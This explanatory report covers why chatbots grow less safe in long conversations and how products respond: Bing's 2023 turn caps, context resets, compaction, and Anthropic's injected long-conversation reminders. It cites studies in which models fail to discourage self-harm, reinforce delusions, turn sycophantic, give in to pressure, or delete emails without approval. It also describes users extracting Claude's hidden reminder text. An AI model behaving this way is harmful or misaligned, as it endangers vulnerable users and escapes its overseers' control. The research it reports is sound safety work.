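# How chatbot makers respond to safety failures in long conversations, from turn caps to chat ending

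## Why chatbots become less safe in long conversations, and where a product can intervene

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People use them for homework, code and recipes, and many also bring them personal troubles. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK in which 33% reported using an AI assistant for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. The companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and to steer people in distress towards help. Many tests of that training use a single message, but real conversations can run to hundreds, and in long conversations the models sometimes stop behaving as they were trained to.

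### How a chatbot puts a reply together

Each time a user sends a message, the product builds one long text, which the model continues with a reply. The text starts with the system prompt, the company's standing instructions, which the user normally never sees. All the earlier turns follow in order, each consisting of a user message and the chatbot's reply, and the newest message goes last. The text grows by one turn with each new message, and it has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account when it writes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as typical for the model to work from both the user's past messages and its own past replies.

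A model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, have the same values at turn 200 of a conversation as at turn 1. If a chatbot refuses a request at turn 3 and grants it at turn 150, the accumulated text must explain the difference, unless the company has swapped the model or the change comes from chance in how models choose words. Nobody can train a model on every possible conversation history, but the company controls what goes into the context window and can intervene there.

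Safety drift is the weakening of a model's safe behaviour as a conversation gets longer. Researchers use "drift" loosely, but *Drift No More?* (2025) separates two senses. Context drift is the loss or corruption of information in the text the model works from, and alignment drift is a departure from the behaviour the developers intended. Safety drift is a type of alignment drift, and context drift may be one of its causes.

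### OpenAI's admission of August 2025

Microsoft found in 2023 that its Bing chatbot could go astray in sessions of 15 or more questions. Later research repeatedly cites a post that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published on 26 August 2025. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) concedes that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

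OpenAI had planned to publish its statement after its next major update, but said it published earlier because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. It did not name the cases. That same month, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued the company for wrongful death, and Bloomberg Law's report on the suit has the same date as OpenAI's statement.

OpenAI's admission is thin evidence, because the company gave no failure rate, no length at which the trouble starts and no account of the cause. Outside researchers have since published some measurements. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the real chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. It replayed stretches of up to 20 messages to current models, then repeated the test with more of the original conversation placed before each stretch. Another model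 scored the replies. Where the user voiced suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the short history and in 41.1% with 350 extra messages, or roughly 175 more turns. The sample is small, and the scoring matched human annotators only about 78% of the time, but *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline using a different method. It inserted statements with and without suicidal thoughts after 0 to 200 turns of psychotherapy transcripts, and the models flagged the suicidal ones less reliably the later they appeared.

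Long conversations do not always become less safe, and models differ a great deal. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a conversation with a user who believes that reality is a computer simulation, at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest and that the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Of the 810 simulated mental-health chats in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), some got steadily worse, some went wrong early and stayed wrong, some recovered, and some barely escalated.

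### Three explanations

One explanation is that the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text as the chat grows. A system prompt of 1,000 words makes up nine-tenths of the text when the user has written 100 words, and about 2% once the chat has reached 50,000. A model weighs all the text in its window as it writes, so the instructions may count for less and less. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues measured a drift away from instructions within eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports a controlled test of 12 newer models over 4,416 trials. Each trial was a simulated debugging session in which the model read a file of eight formatting rules at turn 2. Some rules required something, such as a fixed word at the start of every reply,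 and others banned something, such as bullet points. Between turns 5 and 25, the script asked for a long report, and a program checked every rule. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Gamage reports that repeating the rules before they decay restores compliance.

These rules were about formatting, and one model, Gemma 4 31B, hardly slipped. Length alone doesn't explain the failures either. In two models, Gamage compared the technical material that crowded the context with neutral filler of similar length, and found that the material's content accounted for 62% to 100% of its effect. Across the trials, the amount of text predicted failures, but the turn number did not. This may help explain why two tests of how well models keep to a user's instructions gave different results. In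 *SEQUOR* (2026), accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50 even when the user had set a single rule at the start. In *ComplexIF* (2026), conversation length made no difference between 4 and 10 user turns, but ten turns may be too few to show the effect.

A chatbot's own earlier replies may also make it less safe. Language models are good at continuing a pattern from a few examples, and in a long chat the most common examples are the model's previous answers. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models copy their earlier responses, and do so more strongly with longer contexts, so one bad reply can lead to another. To measure this influence, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept every user message, replaced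 all the earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose only slightly, by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fillers as long as the original replies worked as well as short ones, so the gain did not come from having less text. In 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone badly, there was at least one reply whose replacement alone improved the outcome, though most replacements changed nothing. The tasks were things like mathematics, code and summaries, so these results are only indirect evidence about safety.

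What the model knows about the user can also affect its behaviour. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of real context from 38 people and found that models tended to agree with a user more when they had that context. With a stored profile of the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro's excessive agreement rose by 45%. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models kept their usual helpful-assistant character during bounded tasks and technical questions, but drifted from it when users disclosed emotions or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. If that holds generally, the drift is worst in the conversations where a lapse does most harm. Models' imitation of their own earlier replies does not fully explain the drift. Moore and colleagues controlled for how much of a given behaviour the earlier replies already contained, and found that 100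 extra messages still added about 4 percentage points to GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies and about 6 to its rate of expressing friendship or romance.

In the remaining explanation nothing wears away. The danger arrives in pieces, each of which looks harmless. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes the point that a single message may seem innocent when the pattern over a long conversation does not. Peart and colleagues built the cleanest test of it. With three community mental health support workers they wrote a 21-turn everyday conversation, about cooking and answering a friend's message, and five passing remarks that together suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version the user makes all five remarks at turn 21. In the other they come one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The support workers set the response they would expect, from a gentle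 suggestion of support to putting the task aside, and they hardly lowered it when the remarks were spread out. The models did, over more than 7,400 conversations:

| Model | Replies meeting the standard, remarks together | Replies meeting the standard, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
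| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The conversation is equally long in both versions, so length alone cannot be the cause. A Claude model scored the replies, which could suggest bias given which models did best, but the first author scored 80 replies without knowing which version they came from and agreed closely with the model's scores. A bigger limitation is that the researchers tested the models with no system prompt and with step-by-step reasoning switched off, whereas a finished product adds other safeguards.

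Some models eventually recognize signs of a mental health problem in a long conversation, but they don't always act on them. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user developing psychosis. Claude Opus 4.5 was treating the messages as a possible clinical problem by day 5 and GPT-4o by day 22, while four models never did. GPT-5.1 Instant had settled on a clinical interpretation by day 21 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot.

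### Where a product can act

A company that finds its chatbot drifting can retrain the model, which is slow, or change the product around it. There are six places to do so:

1. To limit the length of the chat, a company can impose a turn cap, a fixed number of turns after which the user must start a new conversation.
2. To change the text the model works from, it can add an injected reminder (instructions that enter the conversation after it has begun, usually unseen by the user), clear the earlier conversation in a context reset, or replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.
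3. Safety routing changes the model that answers, by sending a sensitive message to a different one from the one the user chose, for example a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate text before it replies.
4. What the system remembers is the business of the safety summary, OpenAI's name for a short, temporary note about earlier warning signs that later high-risk conversations can draw on, and for which the company has since published test results.
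5. Chat ending settles whether the conversation continues, since it lets the model close a chat so that nobody can send further messages in it.
6. The company can also speak to the user directly, with break reminders or time limits.

Several of these depend on a classifier, a program that sorts messages or conversations into categories such as sensitive and ordinary. A classifier that evaluates each message separately will miss the cases that Peart and colleagues constructed.

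The measures also work against one another. A context reset removes the bad replies that a model might imitate and restores the system prompt's original share of the text. But it also deletes the remarks about sleep and appetite from turns 1 to 16, so the one at turn 21 seems minor. A reminder keeps both the warning signs and the bad replies in the context.

### What good evidence would look like

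Testing whether a measure works requires running the same conversations with and without it, at several lengths, and counting both the failures it prevents and the harmless chats it disturbs. If a company introduces a reminder together with a new model, nobody can tell which of them helped. A test that stops at ten turns may miss drift, and a test at a single length cannot show where drift begins or whether it levels off, as *Drift No More?* suggests it can. Harmless chats must be counted because a chatbot that answered every mention of a late night with a hotline number would score perfectly on failures prevented. Peart and colleagues therefore ask for test conversations in which the user's remarks are mild and, even taken together, give no cause for concern.

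Little published work fully meets this standard. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, comes close in design. Each of nine simulated users was run with periodic grounding prompts, with a single safety instruction, and with no intervention, for a total of 27 conversations, all 12 turns long. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said GPT-5 had cut the share of poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. That figure compares two models, without giving the length of the conversations or the number of ordinary chats GPT-5 interrupted. It also doesn't measure the effect of the break reminders mentioned in the same statement.

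Outsiders can only partly test chatbots, because most of them reach the models through a developer interface, without the finished product's system prompts, classifiers and memory. Those missing parts may matter a good deal. When Moore and colleagues replayed their chat logs to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, 50.3% of the new replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the old ones. Part of that gap exists because the researchers had selected conversations that went badly. The rest may come from whatever surrounded the model in the product, which only the company can switch on and off.

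## Turn caps: Bing Chat in 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft quickly and publicly changed one of those surrounding parts. It had just opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, running on an OpenAI model, and within days users and reporters were publishing conversations that had gone badly wrong. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of these episodes, describes a New York Times reporter who asked the chatbot about its inner desires. It replied that it loved him, and that he and his wife did not love each other. It claimed to a reporter from The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) repeats a Washington Post account in which the bot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user said they were a journalist.

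On 15 February, Microsoft described the problem in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first week. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or didn't match the tone Microsoft had designed. The company suspected that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. It said most people would never run into this, because it took a lot of prompting, and that it might add a tool for starting from scratch.

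Only the confusion depends directly on length. As a chat grows, old questions accumulate in the text the model works from, and it may mistake one of them for the current question. Mirroring the user's tone could start at the second message, since it needs only an angry or romantic user. A long chat probably makes it worse, because the user has more chances to push and the model has more of its own odd replies to imitate.

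### How the cap worked

On Friday 17 February Microsoft announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, in a second *The new Bing & Edge* post. After the fifth reply, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* explains that Bing then answered no more questions until the user clicked a broom icon beside the search box. This cleared the context, so the model received the next question without any of the earlier ones.

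Under this rule, the model had at most four earlier turns as context for each reply. At first, users had to count turns themselves. After the limit rose to six, Microsoft added a turn counter and a set of stoplights at the bottom of each reply to show when the chat was about to end.

Unlike the session limit, the daily limit capped a person's total use. Fifty turns a day at five turns a session allowed ten full sessions, so a determined user could still talk to Bing all afternoon by clicking the broom icon nine times to start a new session. The daily limit was tighter than it looked, because ordinary Bing searches counted towards it until Microsoft raised it to 100.

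Microsoft relaxed both numbers almost at once. The increases went like this:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Full-length sessions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | 16 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 | 12 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | 15 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | 12 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | 10 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 | 10 |
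| 1 June | 30 | 300 | 10 |

Most of these dates come from executives' posts on Twitter. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* reports the changes of 24 February and 7 March. The 7 March announcement included an apology for a fault that had briefly returned the session limit to six. Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023) and Neowin (2023) quote the announcements of 8 and 13 March. The rise to 20 began as a weekend test, which Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) dates to 25 March. *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023) covers the last increase.

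Microsoft had traced the problem to chats of 15 or more questions. It raised the turn cap to 15 after 24 days and to 30 by June. Either something other than the cap had fixed the problem by then, or Microsoft had decided to accept the risk.

### What changed besides the cap

Alongside the limits, Microsoft removed the chatbot's personality, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Bing now answered any "personal" question, including "How are you?", by saying that it preferred not to continue the conversation. A week later, the company added tags to the text the model works from, which included search results as well as the conversation. The model could mix up parts of this text, especially what the user had said and what it had said itself. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said the tags let the model "disambiguate between different parts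 of the context". gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) reports that he called the tagging a prerequisite for raising the turn limit and for a new version of the prompt, which would change the tone of voice and relax some constraints.

If Parakhin was right, the cap was a stopgap for a formatting fault. By his account, Bing mixed things up more in long chats because they held more unlabelled text, and length mattered less once the text was labelled. He promised "significant" improvements but gave no figures.

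Microsoft also introduced a choice of tones, from "Precise" to "Creative", and changed some behaviours that, by its own account, had constrained Bing's replies unnecessarily or made them seem defensive or adversarial. It listed these changes while the cap stood at six turns, which suggests the cap had not been enough to deal with the defensive replies, though Microsoft gave no examples and did not say how long the chats were.

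### Were five turns the right number?

To support its five-turn cap, Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found the answers they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The second figure has almost no bearing on a five-turn cap, because 50 messages make 25 turns if one counts both sides.

A more useful figure came out the same day. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune, where Prakash was reporting, that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10% therefore ran to more than seven turns, and a five-turn cap would have cut off every one of them. It would also have cut off the chats of 11 to 14 messages, so the share was above one in ten. (If Microsoft counted only the users' messages, the same lower bound holds.)

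These figures are shares of conversations, and one person can have several. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of going past the cap, someone who had ten would have a 65% chance of at least one that did, since 1 − 0.9^10 is about 0.65. Long chats can't have been spread entirely at random, because some people come to a chatbot for long talks and others for a quick answer, so a few talkative users may have produced most of them. Microsoft gave no figures for users in its announcement. It also described people who were searching, although it had said two days earlier that many were using the chat for "social entertainment", and five turns is far too few for them.

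Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* mentions a social media backlash against the cap. Four days after imposing it, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge* that many testers wanted longer chats back, both for searching and for conversation. A commenter at Tom's Hardware complained that Bing could no longer manage the kind of conversations they had thirty years earlier with Dr. Sbaitso, a talking program for home computers.

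### Did the cap make Bing safer?

Microsoft's published information doesn't show whether the cap reduced bad replies. The company released no rate of bad replies from before or after the cap, and it attributed the cap to "a handful of cases" of a kind that its internal testing would not typically find. With so few cases to begin with, a quiet month afterwards is weak evidence that the cap worked. Press coverage in late February and March was mostly about the limits, and the alarming conversations it described were generally from before the cap. But Bing began refusing personal questions at the same time, which also made long declarations of love less likely. Microsoft then introduced the tags, the new prompt and the tone settings, each before or during a rise in the limit, so the cap's effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

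Short sessions could still go wrong. My TechDecisions describes a chat in which Bing listed things it said it had learned about the reporter, starting with a switch to an iPhone 14. The reporter had never mentioned a phone, and Bing then said it had confused the reporter with another user. Microsoft's spokesperson responded by pointing to the new limit of six queries, but a chatbot can invent a fact in a short conversation. It can also give in to pressure in one. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tested 18 current chatbots on simulated conversations with troubled teenagers, includes a transcript in which a chatbot at first declines to diagnose the teen but, after repeated requests, says by the seventh message that the teen has depression. If both sides' messages count, that is the fourth turn, so Microsoft's original cap would not have prevented it.

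A turn cap can also hide signs of danger from the model. Peart and colleagues spread five remarks over 21 turns. A five-turn cap would have put each remark in a separate chat, so no model could have connected them. This may have mattered little for Bing in 2023, which was mainly a search tool, but it would be a serious defect in a chatbot that people confide in.

By September 2023, the limit no longer mattered much even to Microsoft. "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously," Parakhin wrote on 22 September, in a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2023). He described the limit as a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation when the topic changed. He can't have meant "nobody" literally, since OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) reports that some users had been asking for 40 or 50 turns, especially for work on research papers.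 But if almost nobody reached the limit, it was preventing almost nothing. Bing seems to have behaved tolerably with a limit of 30, but this is weaker evidence for the cap if hardly anyone talked for that long, because the longest chats had little chance to go wrong.

A week later a user complained of getting only five messages from Bing Chat in Chrome or Firefox, and Parakhin confirmed that Microsoft was "more careful in other browsers for now", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat History For Personalized Answers Only For Edge Now* (2023). Since using a different browser does not make the model more confused, the number of turns by then depended at least partly on factors other than the model's behaviour.

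### Copilot's limits now

Microsoft later renamed Bing Chat as Copilot, and the 30-turn cap seems to have faded away gradually. In May 2024, Zhamatix (2024) complained of running into the limit at work in a thread on Microsoft's community forum, *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*. Another user replied that Microsoft seemed to be starting to remove it. According to a later, unofficial answer in the thread, Microsoft publishes no conversation limit for the business version, but many customers see chats end after roughly 80 to 120 messages, which would be 40 to 60 turns. The person who answered attributed the limit to performance and the quality of answers.

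The limits Microsoft describes today no longer include a fixed number of turns per conversation, which it set because the model behaved badly in long chats. They concern capacity and money. Free users can chat "subject to available capacity and limits", according to Microsoft's help page on the Copilot app that it began rolling out in August 2026, and anyone who hits a limit can pay for a higher one or come back later. In November 2026 the company began applying "fair use" limits to business users without a paid Copilot licence. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft does not publish the thresholds, which can vary through the day.

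### What a new chat clears

Bing Chat's broom button reset the context. The reasoning behind it is sound, within limits. If the accumulated text has led the model astray, removing that text should restore the model's original behaviour. Asking the model to start over leaves the text in place and only adds another message.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured the difference with multiple-choice questions. For each question, a scripted user argued for a particular wrong answer, more insistently with each message, and then tried to undo the damage in one of several ways. Shnaidman compared the probability that the model then gave to the wrong answer with the probability it gave that answer when nobody had argued for it. The experiment covered 14 combinations of seven open-weight models and two sets of 500 questions. A combination counted as recovered only if the model's answers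 returned almost exactly to what they would have been in a clean chat.

| What happened after the pressure | Combinations recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User asked the model to reset and ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| User withdrew the false claim | 2 |
| A system-level instruction told the model to disregard the pressure | 2 |
| Model checked its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 |
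| A reconstruction of the facts of the task replaced it | 12 |
| The pressure was cut out, or the chat started afresh | 14 |

In the worst cases, asking for a reset did very little. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% in a clean chat on the harder question set, 93% after the pressure and 73% after the user asked for a reset. A larger model from the same family recovered almost completely on the easier set, so the result is not universal. Conversation length was not the cause, since replacing the pressure with neutral chat did not produce the same lasting effect.

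The partial cuts are more informative than the perfect score for a fresh start, because a model with all the pressure removed is doing nearly the same thing as a model that never had any. In the five combinations where the pressure had the most persistent effect, Shnaidman removed it piece by piece. The wrong answer's excess probability was 0.46 with the full history, 0.41 without the strongest message and 0.28 without the strongest two groups of messages. It reached zero only when all the pressure was gone. A product that just drops the oldest messages when the window is full may therefore keep the harmful part if it is recent.

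The models were small, the questions were factual and the pressure came from a template, so none of this directly shows that a fresh chat restores safe behaviour towards someone in distress. The nearest evidence comes from Moore and colleagues, who found that a short history helped but fell well short of solving the problem. With at most 20 messages of history, Gemini 2.5 Pro still showed delusion-linked behaviour in 64.1% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. Those messages came from conversations that had already gone wrong, so the test was closer to trimming a bad chat than to starting a new one.

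A new chat is also less blank than it was in February 2023, because many chatbots now store facts or excerpts from past conversations and add them to the text of later ones. Bing Chat began using people's chat history to personalize its answers in September 2023, so the broom button then cleared the conversation but not necessarily what Bing had kept from it. Bing drew on 90 days of history, a period that Microsoft planned to extend, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft May Extend Bing Chat's History Beyond 90 Days* (2024).

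Memory can carry drift from one conversation into the next. *PersistBench* (2026) calls one such failure memory-induced sycophancy, in which the model bends an answer towards the user's stored beliefs when they are irrelevant to the question. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested whether the assistant's side of an old conversation matters too. With Zep, a commercial memory system, the later rate of sycophancy on moral questions was 24.8% if the assistant had supported the user's mistake in the earlier chat and 15.7% if it had pushed back. The effects of a reply, good or bad, can thus outlast a reset. The rate also fell sharply when users admitted their mistake. This is more encouraging than Shnaidman's result for retractions inside a single chat, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. *OP-Bench* (2026) found more deferential and agreeing language with memory switched on,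 though its evidence for this is a comparison of word clouds.

### Summaries in place of a fresh start

Microsoft ended long conversations, but companies now tend to compact them. In the usual method, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes it, once the text passes a threshold length, the software sends the entire history to a language model with a fixed request for a summary. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that Claude does this near the limit of its context window for paying users who have code execution enabled, so conversations can continue "indefinitely in most cases". Claude can still refer back to the full history. The window of Anthropic's newest models holds a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so only very long chats reach the limit.

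Compaction could in principle act as a partial reset. In Shnaidman's experiment, a neutral summary restored 11 of the 14 combinations. But that summary was meant to leave out the user's advocacy, while ordinary compaction is meant to keep the task going. OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

The clearest losses so far are of instructions that users gave during the conversation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to carry on, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction cut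 the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, and everyday chat was the hardest setting. The researchers had made each of those chats by stitching together over a hundred unrelated conversations, which probably made a single instruction easier to lose than in one continuous conversation.

Safety rules fare better, depending on where they are placed. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, compacted the conversation into a summary and then asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke the rule with the full text in view, but after compaction they broke it 30% of the time. Compaction made no difference when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software did not summarize. When the user had given the same kind of rule in conversation, violations rose by 50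 percentage points. Rules that matched the models' training, such as not disclosing someone's social security number, also mostly held, with an average rise of 6 points.

This is fairly good news for a company worried about its own instructions, since a chatbot's standing safety rules are normally in the system prompt and the training. The user's own words are more likely to be lost. If someone mentions at turn 10 that they have stopped eating, and then spends 300 turns on a novel, the remark reaches the model only if the summary includes it. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen tested remarks of this kind, but Chen found that the model writing the summary mattered more than the model reading it, and that the rule survived in 88% of summaries with a budget of 300 words but in 23% of those with 15. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of the user's standing instructions by extracting them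 into a separate list and attaching it to the summary. OpenAI's safety summaries apply a similar idea to warning signs.

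## Reminders inserted into long conversations

An injected reminder adds instructions close to the point where the model starts writing. It leaves the rest of the conversation intact, whereas turn caps and compaction remove text. The best-known example is the long_conversation_reminder in Anthropic's Claude apps. Anthropic has published its purpose but not its text.

### What Anthropic says about the reminder

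Anthropic posts system prompts for its Claude apps online, and recent ones contain a short passage about reminders. In the 9 November version of *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude that the company may send it reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". Of the six it lists, only long_conversation_reminder has a name that refers to length. The other five, including image_reminder, cyber_warning and ip_reminder, are named after a subject or a kind of risk.

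From these prompts, the process seems to go like this:

1. The user sends a message.
2. Anthropic's software checks whether the condition for a reminder holds.
3. If it does, the software adds the reminder to the end of the user's message.
4. Claude receives the system prompt, the earlier turns and the newest message with the reminder attached, and writes its reply.

Anthropic says the reminder is meant to help Claude "keep its instructions over long conversations". Claude is told to follow the reminder when it is relevant and otherwise to continue normally. The passage is identical in three Anthropic documents from 2026: *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (9 June), *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (24 July) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (1 September).

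This arrangement lets the model decide whether a reminder is relevant. That is sensible when the chat is about a spreadsheet and the reminder is about psychosis. But it also means that a model that has been drifting for 150 turns decides whether a warning about drift applies.

Anthropic doesn't disclose the conversation length that triggers the reminder, how often it recurs or whether old copies stay in the conversation. Its published prompts are incomplete in other ways too. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the pages for current models contain one version of the core prompt, which some chats use when web search is off, and other chats use unpublished versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 could describe detailed rules for its chat-ending tool although the published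 prompt no longer mentioned the tool. When he asked where the rules came from, the model answered that separate blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on.

### The wording users captured in 2025

The reminder is part of the text given to the model, so a user can ask Claude to repeat it. In 2025 users did so and posted the results, which covered flattery, emojis and signs of mania or psychosis, among other things. Anthropic has not confirmed the wording, and a model asked to recite hidden text can misquote it or make it up.

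There is some reason to trust the captures, because all three subjects appear in the system prompt in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), dated 5 August. That prompt tells Claude not to open a reply by praising the question, and to use emojis only if the user asks for them or has just used one. If someone shows signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, Claude should avoid reinforcing their beliefs and share its concerns "without either sugar coating them or being infantilizing". So the captured reminder seems to have repeated rules that Claude already had, which fits the purpose Anthropic later gave.

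Leaked prompt text has also proved accurate in at least one case. Codependent AI's *the truth about long conversation reminders* quotes a leaked passage about the six reminders that matches the official wording in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), dated 18 January. This is weak evidence that leaked copies of the reminder itself are accurate, because the passage comes from the standing prompt, which Anthropic publishes, and not from the reminder.

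The August 2025 prompt doesn't mention reminders. Unless an unpublished part of the prompt covered them, Claude received a block of rules at the end of a user's message without being told who had written it.

### Why the reminder goes at the end

The published prompt for Fable 5 is about 22,000 characters long, or roughly 5,500 tokens by the common rule of thumb of four characters per token in English. The prompt makes up 52% of the text once the conversation has added 5,000 tokens, but only about 5% once it has added 100,000. The real shares differ somewhat because the unpublished blocks make the prompt longer and some newer Claude models split the same text into more tokens.

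A 500-word reminder, or about 700 tokens, barely changes this arithmetic because it takes up less than 1% of a 100,000-token conversation, far less than the system prompt it is supposed to reinforce. Any benefit must therefore come mainly from its position and how recently it arrived. The reply has to answer the last message, and no later conversation follows the instructions in that message, whereas 100,000 tokens of other material separate the system prompt from the reply.

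Putting a reminder at the end of the conversation doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, however. Kalinich and colleagues found that a user's plain statement of suicidal thoughts can have less effect late in a chat, and the same is probably true of a paragraph of general rules.

Adding text at the end also reduces computing costs. Each time a user sends a message, the model needs the whole conversation as input. To avoid reprocessing it all, the software stores the processed form of the text so far in a prompt cache and reuses it as long as the text is identical from the beginning. Text added at the end leaves the cache intact, whereas editing the system prompt at turn 200 means everything after the edit has to be processed again.

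According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), developers using Fable 5.1 pay $10 per million tokens of new input and $0.25 per million tokens read from the cache. At those prices, reading a 100,000-token conversation from the cache costs 2.5 cents, while processing it afresh costs a dollar. Adding a 700-token reminder at the end costs 0.7 cents. Anthropic doesn't publish what its own apps cost to run, but those apps have to do the same computation.

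Newer models add a technical obstacle to edits. Fable 5.2 returns its intermediate reasoning in blocks that developers send back with later requests, and Anthropic's servers check that nothing before each block has changed. If a developer edits the system prompt and then sends back a block produced before the edit, the request returns an error.

### Reminders that last for one turn

When software appends a reminder to a user's message, it must either keep or delete that reminder on the next turn. If it keeps every copy, a 700-token reminder on each of 100 messages would add up to 70,000 tokens, enough to crowd out the conversation. If it deletes the old copy, it changes earlier text, which breaks the cache from that point on and can cause the check on reasoning blocks to fail.

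Anthropic's developer interface now offers a way around this, called turn-scoped system messages. The release notes announce the feature as a beta under 1 September 2026, and its technical label is dated 21 August. A developer adds a system message mid-conversation and sets it to clear when the next user message arrives, so it stays in the model's context for the current turn only. The message remains in the stored history but takes up no tokens there, and it doesn't break the cache or the reasoning blocks. A developer can therefore send a fresh copy every turn without copies building up in the model's context.

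The release notes explain how the feature works but report no test of whether such reminders improve behaviour. After a reminder clears, the reply it shaped stays in the conversation. Because the model tends to copy its own earlier answers, a good reply could carry some of the reminder's effect forward, but an oddly stiff one may make later replies stiff too.

Anthropic's apps might not use this method for the long-conversation reminder. In the November prompt, Anthropic still describes the reminder as text added to the person's own message.

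### Experiments on repeating instructions

Researchers have tested repetition under controlled conditions, though mostly on goals, formatting or office tasks and seldom on conversations with people in distress. Several of these experiments have come up already for other reasons. Here is how they bear on reminders:

| Work | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gamage | The formatting rules again, before they had decayed | Compliance returned |
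| *Drift No More?* | Reminders of the goal during simulated conversations | Less departure from the goal |
| Wang and colleagues | The user's instruction again, straight after compaction | Unapproved deletions in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30 |
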